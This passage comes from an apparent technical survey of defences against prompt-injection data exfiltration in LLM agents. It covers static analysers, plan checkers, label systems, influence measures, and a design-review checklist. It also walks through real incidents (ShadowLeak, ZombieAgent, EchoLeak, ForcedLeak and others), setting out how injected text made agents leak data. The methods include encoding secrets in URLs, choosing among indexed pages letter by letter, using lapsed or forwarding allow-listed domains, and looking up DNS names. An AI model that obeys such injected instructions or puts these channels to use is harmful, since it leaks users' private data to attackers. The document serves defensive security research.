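|---|---|
| Groups of similar suspicious paths reported | 549 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 118, in 87 servers |
| Rejected by manual review | 431 |

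Hou and colleagues confirmed only about one alarm in five. In a first round of review, the most common reason for rejecting an alarm was that the user's input did not actually control where the request went (122 cases). In another 53 cases, the destination was effectively fixed. The researchers caution that these counts do not directly measure precision, because they confirmed only paths that met a strict standard for disclosure. The counts also don't measure how many vulnerabilities remain in servers where the analysis raised no alarm. Almost all the confirmed paths (111) led to code execution, so the study provides more evidence about that danger than about less noticeable leaks through permitted requests.

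An agent's own code needs a different analysis because many of its data flows never appear as ordinary function calls. For example, a developer may give a research agent a search tool and allow it to hand over to a second agent that can send email. In the code, the search tool and the second agent are just entries in two lists. The framework that runs the agents connects them, so text from a web page can end up in an outgoing email.

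*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser that interprets such entries in five frameworks. The analyser draws a graph of every tool call and handover the code permits, since nobody can predict which ones the LLM will choose. Among 5,399 open-source projects, it found 238 in which text from a prompt could reach the arguments of a sensitive tool, most often one that sends data out. Many of these routes may be harmless. An email agent, for example, needs a route from its prompt to its email tool, and a warning about that route matters only if a stranger can write part of the prompt.

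Including every permitted route in the graph causes false alarms, but if the graph really is complete, a missing path means that no flow exists. In practice, neither analyser handles all code, and MCP-BiFlow also relies on an LLM for unclear cases. A clean result from either therefore shows that the search found no flow, but does not prove that none exists.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A generated plan is much easier to analyse than a whole product. CaMeL checks its planner's Python program one tool call at a time, as the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) also checks the whole program before its first call.

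CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. Each point records which tool the program calls there, which tools it has already called, and whether the arguments come from trusted sources. A model checker, which is software that explores every route through the map, then tests rules written in temporal logic. One rule is

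```text
AG(call_send_direct_message -> recipient_trusted)
```

`AG` means "at every point on every route" and the arrow means "implies", so the rule forbids any direct message whose recipient comes from an untrusted source.

Suppose the plan reads a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends an email to that address. Anyone who can post in the channel could have supplied the address, so CaMeLoT marks it as tainted. The model checker finds that the last step breaks the rule and returns the sequence of steps that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT describes the violation to the planner, which tries to write a better plan. No tool has run yet, so the feedback contains nothing from the channel.

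Temporal logic can also express rules about order, which CaMeL's checks on single calls cannot naturally do. A developer can require that an agent never sends anything after it reads email, or that it gets approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT with seven such rules for a security team's agent and seven plans they had written to break them. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond CaMeL, so the test demonstrates what the logic can express but isn't a fair comparison of the two systems.

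Some facts are unavailable before the plan runs. A calendar event's description may come from the user or from someone who sent an invitation, and the plan doesn't show which. CaMeLoT treats such values as tainted, so it sometimes blocks safe plans. It also leaves most checks on who may read a value to CaMeL. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks for agents. On 75 plans that would have done what the user wanted, the two systems agreed 59 times. CaMeL alone blocked nine of the others and CaMeLoT alone blocked seven. Nikolaou and colleagues ran this comparison without injections, so it measures how well the early check can replace the later one, not how well either protects against attacks.

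When a program contains a loop, CaMeLoT keeps the map finite by replacing the loop's condition with a free choice between continuing and stopping, so the map includes every number of repetitions. This may produce a false alarm about a route the real program would never take, but it doesn't leave out any route the program could take.

### Making the compiler reject a leak

Another approach enforces the rule through the programming language the agent writes in. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala 3, whose compiler can track capabilities. A capability is a value in the program that grants access to something, such as a file or a network connection. The compiler gives each function a type that lists the capabilities the function uses, and rejects code whose types do not match before it runs.

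Their system, TACIT, puts private text in a wrapper called `Classified`. Agent code can work on the text only through the wrapper's `map` operation, which accepts functions that use no capabilities. If `secret` is a wrapped password and `file` is an ordinary file, the compiler treats these two lines differently:

```scala
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)             // accepted
secret.map(text => { file.write(text); text })   // rejected
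```

The first function only computes a new text, and the result stays in the wrapper. The second also writes the password to a file, so its type lists `file` and does not match what `map` requires. A function that sent the password over the network would fail for the same reason. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the LLM receives only asterisks, while the user sees the full text on screen.

The check covers every input because it depends on the code's types, not on what the password or a web page contains. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two LLMs, including trials with injections and direct requests for secrets. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The wrapped agents still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of ordinary tasks, respectively, including some that involved summarising private documents.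 These completion rates are the useful finding, since the security argument does not rest on a sample of attacks.

That argument requires a reviewer to trust the compiler, the library that defines the wrapper and the tools, and the software that runs the code. If the agent needs an LLM to summarise private text, it sends the text to a separate local model, and the reviewer must also trust that model to keep nothing between calls. The wrapper protects only confidentiality, so an injection can still cause the agent to misuse any ordinary file it has permission to change.

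### Labels that only become stricter

Plan checks and run-time checks share the drawback that reading more can never lift a restriction, as Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA*. Labels combine as they do in FIDES, and combining them cannot add a permitted reader or raise the level of trust.

Suppose an agent starts with trusted data that Ann, Bob and Carol may all receive. It reads a stranger's web page and then a payroll file that only Ann and Bob may see. From then on, it cannot write to Carol or take any action that requires trusted data, whatever else it reads. With three people and two trust levels, the label can tighten at most four times, after which the agent can't send anything to anyone.

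Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested this kind of check on an agent that writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. The checker carries labels through the plan and rejects it if any step breaks a policy. On AgentDojo, the check reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. It stopped about 53% of all runs, typically because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to an action that required trusted input. In 949 attack attempts, it reduced the number of successful attacks from four to none.

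The gain in security was small partly because of the type of attack tested. SPA's planner never reads tool outputs, so instructions hidden in them had little chance of success even without the label check. The check matters more when an attacker supplies a false value, such as an account number on an invoice, without changing the plan. Girrens and Wang say that the benchmark is also only a weak test of attacks that lie dormant in the agent's memory.

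### Recovering from a blocked action

APPA tries to get blocked agents moving again without loosening their labels for good. It checks the label an agent would have after a call, before allowing the call. This catches a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one operation, which a check of the agent's current label would allow. When APPA blocks a call, it reports which registered steps could make the call acceptable. Each step moves some of the burden of proof elsewhere:

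| Recovery step | What it does | What a reviewer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | An approver allows one exact call, without changing the agent's label | The approver, which may be a person, ordinary code or another LLM |
| Sanitiser | Registered code makes a cleaned copy of the data with a less strict label | The code removes everything that justified the stricter label |
| Cast | A registered procedure labels the output of a tool that had no label | The new label is at least as strict as the correct one |
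| Child branch | A temporary copy of the conversation reads the data and returns a value in a fixed format | The decision to treat the returned value as trusted, or as fit for more readers |
| Required earlier step | The agent completes a missing step, such as opening a ticket | The tool's report that the step succeeded |

These steps partly help with the user's question about whether the restaurant in a friend's email is open tonight. A child branch can read the email without tightening the main conversation's label. But the branch must reply in the fixed format, which allows only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a closed list. It can return the restaurant's name only if the name is on a list that the main agent supplied. Otherwise the agent needs approval, for example from the user, to fetch the exact page it wants.

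A closed list still leaves the attacker a few bits of influence, as with the endorsed tags in LLMbda, because the format guarantees that the answer is on the list but not that it is true. If another LLM makes the rulings, those calls are protected by a filter. APPA limits what that LLM may approve, but within those limits the system is only as reliable as the LLM's judgement.

These steps account for much of APPA's usefulness. On 20 simulated office tasks, each run repeatedly, the full system completed 87–91%, with no successful attacks in 600 runs. With one of the three LLMs, completion fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the suggested recovery steps. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the tasks and policies themselves, so the results depend on accurate labels and well-chosen approvers, which a company would have to provide for its own tools.

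SPA handles the narrower problem of reusing results from earlier requests without letting them influence the current planner. Suppose the agent stored an invoice on Monday and the user asks on Tuesday to pay it. The planner sees a description of the invoice and its format, but not its contents. The plan can retrieve the invoice, which keeps its original label, so the integrity check still blocks the payment if the account number came from a stranger. With the label check on, later plans retrieved the result a task needed in 89.9% of cases where an earlier request had stored it.

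SPA has no step that turns untrusted data into trusted data, so it avoids the judgements in APPA's table but also recovers less. A reviewer still has to trust its policies and the labels on its tools. The planner also reads the descriptions of installed tools, where the maker of a malicious tool could put instructions. SPA can hide these descriptions by letting the planner invent the tools it needs and then matching them to real ones. With this option, about three quarters of runs failed at matching, and the share of tasks completed fell to 14.1% even without the label check.

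### Measuring influence inside the model

More precise labels would avoid some of these blocks, if software could tell which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. Xu and colleagues' Sightline estimates this from attention. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much the LLM's output changes when its input changes slightly.

An LLM first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. GIF estimates, in bits, how much the next token would reveal about small random changes to the embeddings of one passage. In one example, a recruiting agent has a recruiter's rules for choosing candidates, but it obeys an instruction hidden in a candidate's CV to recommend them at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the recruiter's rules and 16 to the remaining text. A policy could block the recommendation because untrusted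 text influenced it most.

The exact quantity is too expensive to compute, so GIF replaces the model near the current prompt with a simpler one, in which the output is a linear function of the change plus random noise. If the matrix $A$ describes that function and $\tau$ is the size of the changes, the information that gets through is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det(I + \tau A A^{\top}).$$

Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that, under certain smoothness assumptions, their measure does not undercount the true flow as the changes become very small. The proof covers only small changes around one prompt, but an attacker can replace the whole passage, and the new wording may have a great deal of influence even if the current wording has little.

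Repeating the measurement for each new prompt does not fully close this gap. Suppose an instruction makes the LLM almost certain to write "yes", and deleting it would change the answer to "no". Slightly altering the instruction barely changes the output, so the local measure is small despite the instruction's large effect. With two possible tokens, the output's sensitivity is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes". This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. Other tokens in a longer answer may still reveal the instruction's influence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will.

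GIF detected nearly all the harmful flows in tests on three benchmarks, so it is a promising way to choose which passages to check more closely. But a system that blocks an action when a score passes a threshold is a filter with an error rate. By contrast, if a design keeps an email out of a separate call, the email cannot influence that call, however the attacker words it.

### Routes outside the analysis

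An analyser finds routes only to the sinks on its list. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) notes that existing tools for JavaScript typically look for the dangers of web applications, such as database queries, whereas agents also need checks on what they write to memory and logs. If the list for the email assistant includes the fetch tool but not the code that displays summaries, the analyser will not report that a summary could leak a reset link through an image address. Timing is harder to list as a sink. In TACIT, a function that passes every type check could still run longer for some passwords than for others, which would reveal a bit of information to anyone who can time it.

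Labels can also be wrong from the start. TACIT wraps files from folders that someone has marked as classified. If an employee has copied a password into a settings file outside those folders, the agent receives it as plain text and the compiler does not stop the agent from sending it out.

Other routes pass through software that the analyser never examines. When TACIT lets an agent start an external program, the type check ends there, and only the list of permitted commands still offers protection. Similarly, analysing one MCP server cannot show what happens when an agent combines it with another. The three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" may come from three different servers, each working as intended. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 27.2% of MCP servers offer at least one tool that an attacker could use in such a combination.

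Static analysis can miss vulnerabilities in code that the tool cannot properly parse. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of nine deliberately vulnerable servers in which static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the tool could not properly parse JavaScript. Monitoring the JavaScript servers as they ran exposed all seven.

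## Deployed designs that leaked

Companies have shipped many products with rules against exfiltration, and researchers have repeatedly found routes that the rules left open. A published leak refutes the no-flow claim for the design as it was at the time. It usually also reveals a false assumption that other designs may share. Most of the leaks below are researchers' demonstrations rather than known thefts. In each leak, the model followed injected instructions and the rules around it failed to keep the data in.

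### What an address may contain

In early 2023 Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI that an injection could make ChatGPT leak data without a click. The model wrote an image address containing private data, and the user's app sent that data out when it requested the image. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same fault, and that May Microsoft blocked most outside images. OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` in December 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI did not make clear how the check decided that an address was safe, and Rehberger found ways around it. The macOS and iOS apps did not run the check. A reviewer could have found that gap without knowing how the check judged addresses, by listing every program that displays ChatGPT's replies and asking whether each one runs the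 check.

The check also covered only images in replies. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode in which an agent browses for up to half an hour and writes a report. The agent could read the user's Gmail, and the security company Radware observed no comparable limit on the addresses its browsing tool could open. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which one email made the agent find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox and send them to an outside server as part of a web address. The browsing tool sent the request from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company could not have seen it on its own network.

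The agent's training gave some protection. The agent refused Radware's first attempts and would not put readable personal details in a web address. But it agreed to send them in encoded form, and the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. Radware reported the leak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Asking which components can send a web request, and which rule governs each one, would have exposed the leak.

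OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from building or altering addresses, so it could open an address only exactly as received. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes the company's next attack, which complied with that rule. The attacker's email supplied 37 complete addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent opened the addresses that spelled out the secret, and the attacker's server logged them. Radware also prepared separate addresses for each position in the text, so the attacker could still read the secret if the requests arrived out of order.

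The press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* diagnoses the flaw too narrowly when it blames OpenAI for not restricting the addition of a single letter to an address. The letters were only labels, and the attacker could have used 37 unrelated addresses equally well, as long as they could read the logs. A reviewer would do better to ask whether the model may choose among addresses that a stranger supplied. OpenAI fixed the attack on 16 December 2025 by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT would open. One way a link could qualify was by appearing in a well-known public index.

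OpenAI announced the general rule on 28 January 2026 in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. An agent may open an address automatically only if that exact address is already in an index built by OpenAI's crawler, which records public web addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts. Otherwise the system tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user and waits for a decision.

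OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it inadequate. Many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a request can begin at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. The index rule is better justified, because an address that existed before the conversation and independently of it is unlikely to contain data from it.

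The agent's choice of address can still depend on private data. Rehberger points out that anyone with a large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit. An injection can tell the model which page stands for which character. He described this trick in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI's technical paper on the rule acknowledges it too. He expects that some OpenAI developers will not know about the safeguard and release features without it, as happened with the macOS and iOS apps.

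Anthropic had a similar rule for `web_fetch`, the tool that the Claude chat assistant uses to read pages. The tool could also follow links inside pages it had already fetched, until Anthropic removed that permission in July 2026. This exception was more useful to an attacker than a fixed list of 37 addresses, because each page could contain a new set of links for the next letter. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Ayush Paul used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer.

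The exception appeared in Anthropic's documentation for the developer version of the tool, which listed earlier fetch results among the permitted sources of addresses. Willison quoted that documentation in September 2025, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. Anyone who had asked who could write those results would have found the flaw ten months before the fix. Anthropic declined to pay Paul a bounty because it had already found the flaw itself. The remaining rule still lets Claude choose among search results, which also include pages written by strangers.

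The developer version also accepted any address in a "user message". Willison objected that many applications paste emails and other outside text into such messages. People also paste in outside text themselves. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside server. Developers who trust everything in a user message therefore need evidence that the user wrote it.

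### How much a choice can carry

The exact-address rule, the public index and `web_fetch` all restricted what an address could contain but left the model a choice among addresses. That choice has a residual capacity. If an attacker can see which of $K$ addresses the agent opens, and in what order, then $n$ fetches carry up to

$$n\log_2 K \text{ bits.}$$

With 36 addresses, each fetch carries $\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$ bits, so ten fetches can leak a password of ten random lowercase letters and digits. A six-digit code takes four fetches, since $36^4$ is about 1.7 million, and a 128-bit key takes 25.

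An attacker with more indexed pages needs fewer fetches. Rehberger suggests that thousands of pages would be possible. With 4,096 pages, each fetch carries 12 bits, so the 128-bit key takes 11 fetches.

He also proposes two countermeasures. The system could cache each response for a few minutes, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either would disrupt simple spelling, because most words and passwords repeat characters. But an attacker can design a code that never repeats an address, and the loss is then small unless the order of the requests is hidden as well:

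| Addresses | Restriction | Capacity of ten fetches |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | None | $10\log_2 36 \approx 51.7$ bits |
| 36 | No repeats | $\log_2(36 \times 35 \times \dots \times 27) \approx 49.7$ bits |
| 36 | No repeats, and the attacker cannot see the order | $\log_2\binom{36}{10} \approx 27.9$ bits |
| 4,096 | None | $10\log_2 4096 = 120$ bits |

Banning repeat visits to an address helps in a long session because the attacker eventually runs out of addresses. If the attacker has 36 addresses and can't see the order in which the agent opens them, they learn only whether it opened each one, which is at most 36 bits however long the session lasts. The ban would hardly limit an attacker with thousands of indexed pages.

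These figures are upper limits, since the model also has to carry out the code without mistakes. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested splitting a secret across several requests, which reduced one measure of the attack's success by 73%. Splitting can also defeat a check that inspects each request alone, because no single request contains the whole secret. A useful limit therefore has to apply to the total number of fetches, across sessions if the attacker can return. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode uses cached pages for ordinary browsing, so it does not need to count those fetches.

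### Protection in one order only

ZombieAgent also got past a rule about memory, the ChatGPT feature that stores facts about a user between conversations. To keep injected instructions out of memory, OpenAI had blocked a chat from using it once the chat had used a connector, such as the one for Gmail. ChatGPT also could not open an attacker's address that came from memory.

Radware found that a chat could still use the two features in the reverse order, reading memory first and using a connector afterwards. A malicious file, shared once by the user, could write an instruction into memory telling ChatGPT to read a certain email before every reply. That email contained the addresses, so the ban on opening addresses from memory did not apply. From then on, each new conversation could leak data. A reviewer would ask whether the rule still holds when the order of the two features is reversed.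 In terms of Dongol's fence theorem, memory also broke the assumption that a new session starts clean.

Claude Code asks at startup whether the user trusts a folder before working in it, but it used to read the folder's settings before asking. Those settings could include commands to run, so a developer who downloaded a stranger's project could run the stranger's code without approving anything. Anthropic received three reports of this kind of flaw between mid-2025 and January 2026, and changed Claude Code to read the settings only after the user accepts. A reviewer could have found the flaw by checking what the program reads before the user answers.

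### Allow-lists

An allow-list looks easier to review than a rule about addresses, because the reviewer can read every entry. The difficulty is knowing what each entry permits. These four products all had a list of approved destinations:

| Product | Approved destination | How data reached an outsider | Question about the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own API | The API accepted uploads to anyone's account | Whose account can receive the data? |
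| Superhuman, January 2026 | Google's document site | The same domain hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in an address | What else runs on this domain? |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A public service that logs web requests | Anyone could create a log there and read it | Can a stranger read what arrives? |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | An expired Salesforce-related domain | Anyone could buy it | Who owns the domain today? |

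Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. The machine could contact only a short list of domains. The list had to include Anthropic's application programming interface (API), through which software uses Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. But the API also stores files, and it puts each file in the account whose key is sent with the upload. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release, demonstrated an injection that gave Cowork the attacker's key. Cowork then uploaded a confidential loan document to the attacker's account without asking for approval.

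Rehberger had reported the same hole in Claude's code-running tool on 25 October 2025, before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* gives the upload limit as 30 megabytes per file. Choosing among 36 addresses sends 5.2 bits per fetch, so sending 30 megabytes that way would take about 46 million fetches. An allow-list that admits one storage service can therefore leak far more data than a rule that leaves a choice among addresses, even though the list looks stricter.

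Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork works much like that. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and now passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

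Anthropic now describes each entry on an allow-list as a "capability grant", since it permits every function that an agent can reach through the domain. The company also concludes that its custom proxy failed, while standard components such as the virtual machine held up. That conclusion is slightly unfair, because the proxy enforced the list correctly and the mistake was to assume that any data sent to Anthropic's domain was going to Anthropic itself.

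A reviewer also has to check which traffic the allow-list covers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Cowork's web search and fetch tools bypass its network controls entirely. Anthropic documents this, but an administrator who reads only the allow-list could easily miss it.

Google Antigravity, a programming tool, had a similar gap in its restriction on reading files. By default, it would not open files that a project had marked for exclusion, which often contain passwords. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the agent was refused such a file, then printed it with an ordinary system command, which the restriction did not cover. It sent the contents to the approved logging service through its browser. The reviewer would have had to check every way the system could read a file, as well as every way it could send one.

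ForcedLeak, a leak in Salesforce's Agentforce platform, shows that an allow-list can become unsafe without anyone editing it. Agentforce runs agents that work with customer records. Strangers can add records by filling in a contact form on a company's website, and an agent reads the form when an employee asks about it. An instruction in the form's description field made the agent put customers' email addresses into an image address. The browser was allowed to load images only from approved domains, but the registration of one of them had lapsed. Noma Security bought that domain for about $5 and received the data, according to The Hacker News (2025).

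In a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce's products, Noma said the leak "would have been impossible" without the lapsed domain. So the fixed rule would have prevented it if someone had checked who owned each domain on the list. The check has to be repeated, because a domain's owner can change whenever its registration expires.

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* had already announced on 25 August 2025 that, to protect against injections, agents would need human confirmation for actions such as resetting a password or creating a support case. But ForcedLeak used none of these actions, because the data left when the browser displayed an answer. Salesforce recovered the domain and, on 8 September, began blocking agents from producing links to addresses not on a trusted list.

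Each customer can extend that list, so its administrators take on part of the risk. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that an entry may use a wildcard to cover all of a site's subdomains, and that it applies throughout the organisation, not only to agents. PromptArmor advises against wildcards that cover sites where users can publish their own content. An administrator who approves a whole hosting service to allow one page also approves pages published by the service's other customers.

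### Requests sent by other software

Some leaks happen after the agent has finished. The agent writes a message, and a different program sends the data out when it displays the message.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for Microsoft 365, asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message in the chat application Teams, unless the message is to its own user. A message that gives users their own data can still leak it to others, because it can contain images from outside websites, which Outlook or Teams requests when the user opens the message. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an injection could put private data in the addresses of those images. The attack succeeded in all five trials.

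The data in this case were download links. Copilot Cowork can create links that let anyone who has them download a file without signing in. A few hundred characters in an image address can therefore give an attacker an entire document, which is a reason not to judge a leak by its size in bits alone.

PromptArmor treated this as a design risk rather than a specific bug. As a workaround, it suggested that administrators block downloads from selected SharePoint sites, where Microsoft 365 stores shared files. People can then view those files only in a browser and cannot print or synchronise them. A narrower remedy would be to remove outside images from any message the agent writes. The exception for messages to oneself would have looked less safe if someone had asked what Outlook and Teams do when they display a message.

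Many chat applications fetch linked pages to show previews of them. If an agent posts a link to an attacker's site with private data in the address, the application sends that data to the attacker before anyone clicks. Willison (2024) warned of this problem with Slack and passed on Rehberger's advice that developers can turn off previews for the messages their software posts. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, a newer and popular open-source assistant, leaked data the same way through Telegram with the default settings. One line in OpenClaw's configuration file turns the previews off.

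No rule inside OpenClaw's browsing tool could have stopped that request, because Telegram sent it. The reviewer has to check which programs will process the agent's output and whether any of them contacts addresses in that output.

Network logs are a better way to tell whether data has left than checks on the text of the reply. In local tests reported in *Silent Egress*, attacks that used automatic link previews made an agent send an unwanted request about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks because the reply looked normal. Network logs recorded the requests and produced no false alarms in the control runs.

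Developers may overlook that a search query can also send data out. Notion, an application for notes and company documents, added agents with web search in September 2025. Willison describes a leak that Abi Raghuram demonstrated a day later. The search tool accepted web addresses as well as ordinary queries, so hidden text in a PDF could make the agent "search" for an address containing a client list. The query, including the list, then went to the attacker's server.

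Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting web addresses. That would close the reported route, but the search provider would still receive every query, along with any private data in it. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) reproduced the fault outside Notion, in a test agent that combined a company's documents with web search. A blog post that the agent was summarising made it send the company's data out through the search tool. A reviewer could have caught the fault by asking who receives the text of a query.

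### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, got past both a filter and a fixed rule. Copilot searches its user's email and documents to answer questions. The attacker sent an email, which Copilot later retrieved while answering the user. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the email passed because it read like ordinary instructions to its human recipient. Copilot then put private data in an image address.

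The user's browser could load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and offered a service that fetched other addresses on request. The browser contacted that domain, which forwarded the request to the attacker. OpenAI later gave this redirect problem as a reason against lists of trusted sites. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. To catch the problem, a reviewer of the list would have had to check whether any approved domain forwards requests elsewhere.

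The image rule either blocks every leak through images or, if it has a hole, blocks none by an attacker who knows the route. Its failure rate therefore can't be multiplied by the classifier's as if the two were independent chances to stop an attack. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of attack emails. The leak rate through images is zero if the rule has no hole and the full 1% if it has one. With a hole, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, so a reviewer still needs to find the hole even when a good filter stands in front of it.

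Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, described ForcedLeak to The Hacker News as a variant of EchoLeak. Both attacks started with text that a stranger could submit and ended with an image from an approved domain. The flaw in Salesforce's list was an expired domain, whereas the flaw in Microsoft's was a forwarding service. A reviewer who had learned to look only for forwarding services would therefore have missed the expired domain.

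### Missing successes

These incidents don't show how often designs with fixed rules withstand attack. To estimate that, a reviewer would need to know how many such designs exist and how many have withstood researchers' attacks, but researchers rarely publish failed attacks. For the same reason, the large number of named vulnerabilities involving fixed rules doesn't show that fixed rules are weaker than filters. Researchers may be less likely to report one more email that got past a classifier than a flaw in a rule, which they can name, date and fix.

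Vendors' decisions also affect which leaks are recorded. Anthropic took less than an hour to close Rehberger's report about its file storage as a model safety issue outside its policy, then said five days later that such reports were in scope. Google classed a report that Antigravity leaked data through images as intended behaviour. If the researchers had not made their findings public, neither case would appear in a count of incidents.

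*The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a rare published case of a deployed product that did not leak. The tests measured whether outside content could make an agent reveal a secret it had instructions to protect. With some attacks, a model accessed through OpenAI's API leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials, but the ChatGPT product did not leak it in any of the 48 valid trials. The product's internals were not visible, so the tests could not identify the cause of the difference. A fixed rule, a filter or the product's own instructions could each have produced the result, so a developer cannot copy the protection from this study. 48 trials without a leak would also not be surprising even if about 6% of such attacks worked.

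For the same reason, the absence of new reports after a fix is weak evidence that the fix works. Radware first reported ZombieAgent seven or eight weeks after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak. In between, no one had published a counterexample to the exact-address rule, but an agent could still leak data through its choice of which address to open.

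## What a design review should examine

Most of those leaks followed routes that the design permitted, so a reviewer could have found them on paper before release. A design review looks for such routes in order:

1. List every point where untrusted input enters.
2. List every outbound channel.
3. Draw the paths between them and record what, if anything, blocks each one.
4. Check that each rule covers every route, runs outside the model's control and is on by default.
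5. Examine what the rules still permit, including allow-list entries, small choices, human approvals and data kept between sessions.
6. Decide which changes will require a new review.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar approach called source-sink analysis, which looks for the kind of route that taint analysis traces through code.

### Entry points

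For each piece of text the model reads, the reviewer asks who could have written it. Where the text is stored doesn't answer this question. For example, anyone who can send the user an invitation can write in the user's calendar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker may even control the names of files in a folder.

Some untrusted text, such as the descriptions of installed tools, usually reaches the model before any email or web page. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A fixed rule that withdraws an agent's tools when the agent first opens an email takes effect too late to stop an instruction in a tool description.

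Error messages are easy to forget because developers mostly think about successful results. Suppose an attacker sends an invitation that a calendar tool cannot read, and the tool returns "invalid title:" followed by the title. The error message then brings the attacker's text into the prompt.

The list of model inputs needs a separate line for each format, since a check on one format may not apply to another. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the example of an organisation that filters typed requests while its model also reads text inside images. Memory, messages from other agents and text the user pastes also belong on the list.

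### Outbound channels

For each output, the reviewer asks who can observe its effect. A shared document is an outbound channel if an outsider can open it. A refusal is also an outbound channel if an outsider can see it and private data can affect whether it happens.

Looking up a domain name can leak data even when a firewall blocks the connection that follows. Before a program contacts a website, it queries name servers for the site's numerical address. If it looks up `k7f2q9.evil.example`, the query normally reaches a server run by the owner of `evil.example`, who can read `k7f2q9`. Each part of a name can hold 63 characters. With an alphabet of 32 letters and digits, each character encodes 5 bits, so a 128-bit key takes 26 characters and fits in a single lookup.

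Logs are outbound channels when outsiders can read them, for example when an open-source project publishes the output of its automatic builds. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends logging prompts, tool calls and internal reasoning. This helps investigators but creates another copy of any private data in the prompts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends keeping the records needed to review an action while minimising the private content in them.

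It may be impossible to list every channel by studying the program alone. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it an open research question whether AI could examine a system and show exactly which network calls that system could ever make. A reviewer can avoid much of this difficulty if the network blocks everything by default, because the list of exceptions limits the network channels whatever the program tries to do. But the reviewer still has to examine the email programs and browsers that display the agent's output on other machines.

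### Paths and what blocks them

The reviewer next draws the system as a diagram of model calls, tools and stored data, with an arrow wherever one passes data to another. Because a model's output may depend on everything it has read, each model call connects all its inputs to all its outputs. A path from an entry point to an outbound channel may run through several calls, or through a note that one session saves and another reads. The diagram should also show where private data joins each path.

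The reviewer should record each path as absent, blocked by a fixed rule, blocked by a filter, or open. A path is absent if no arrows connect its ends. If both a rule and a filter protect a path, the reviewer should record both but base the no-flow claim only on the rule.

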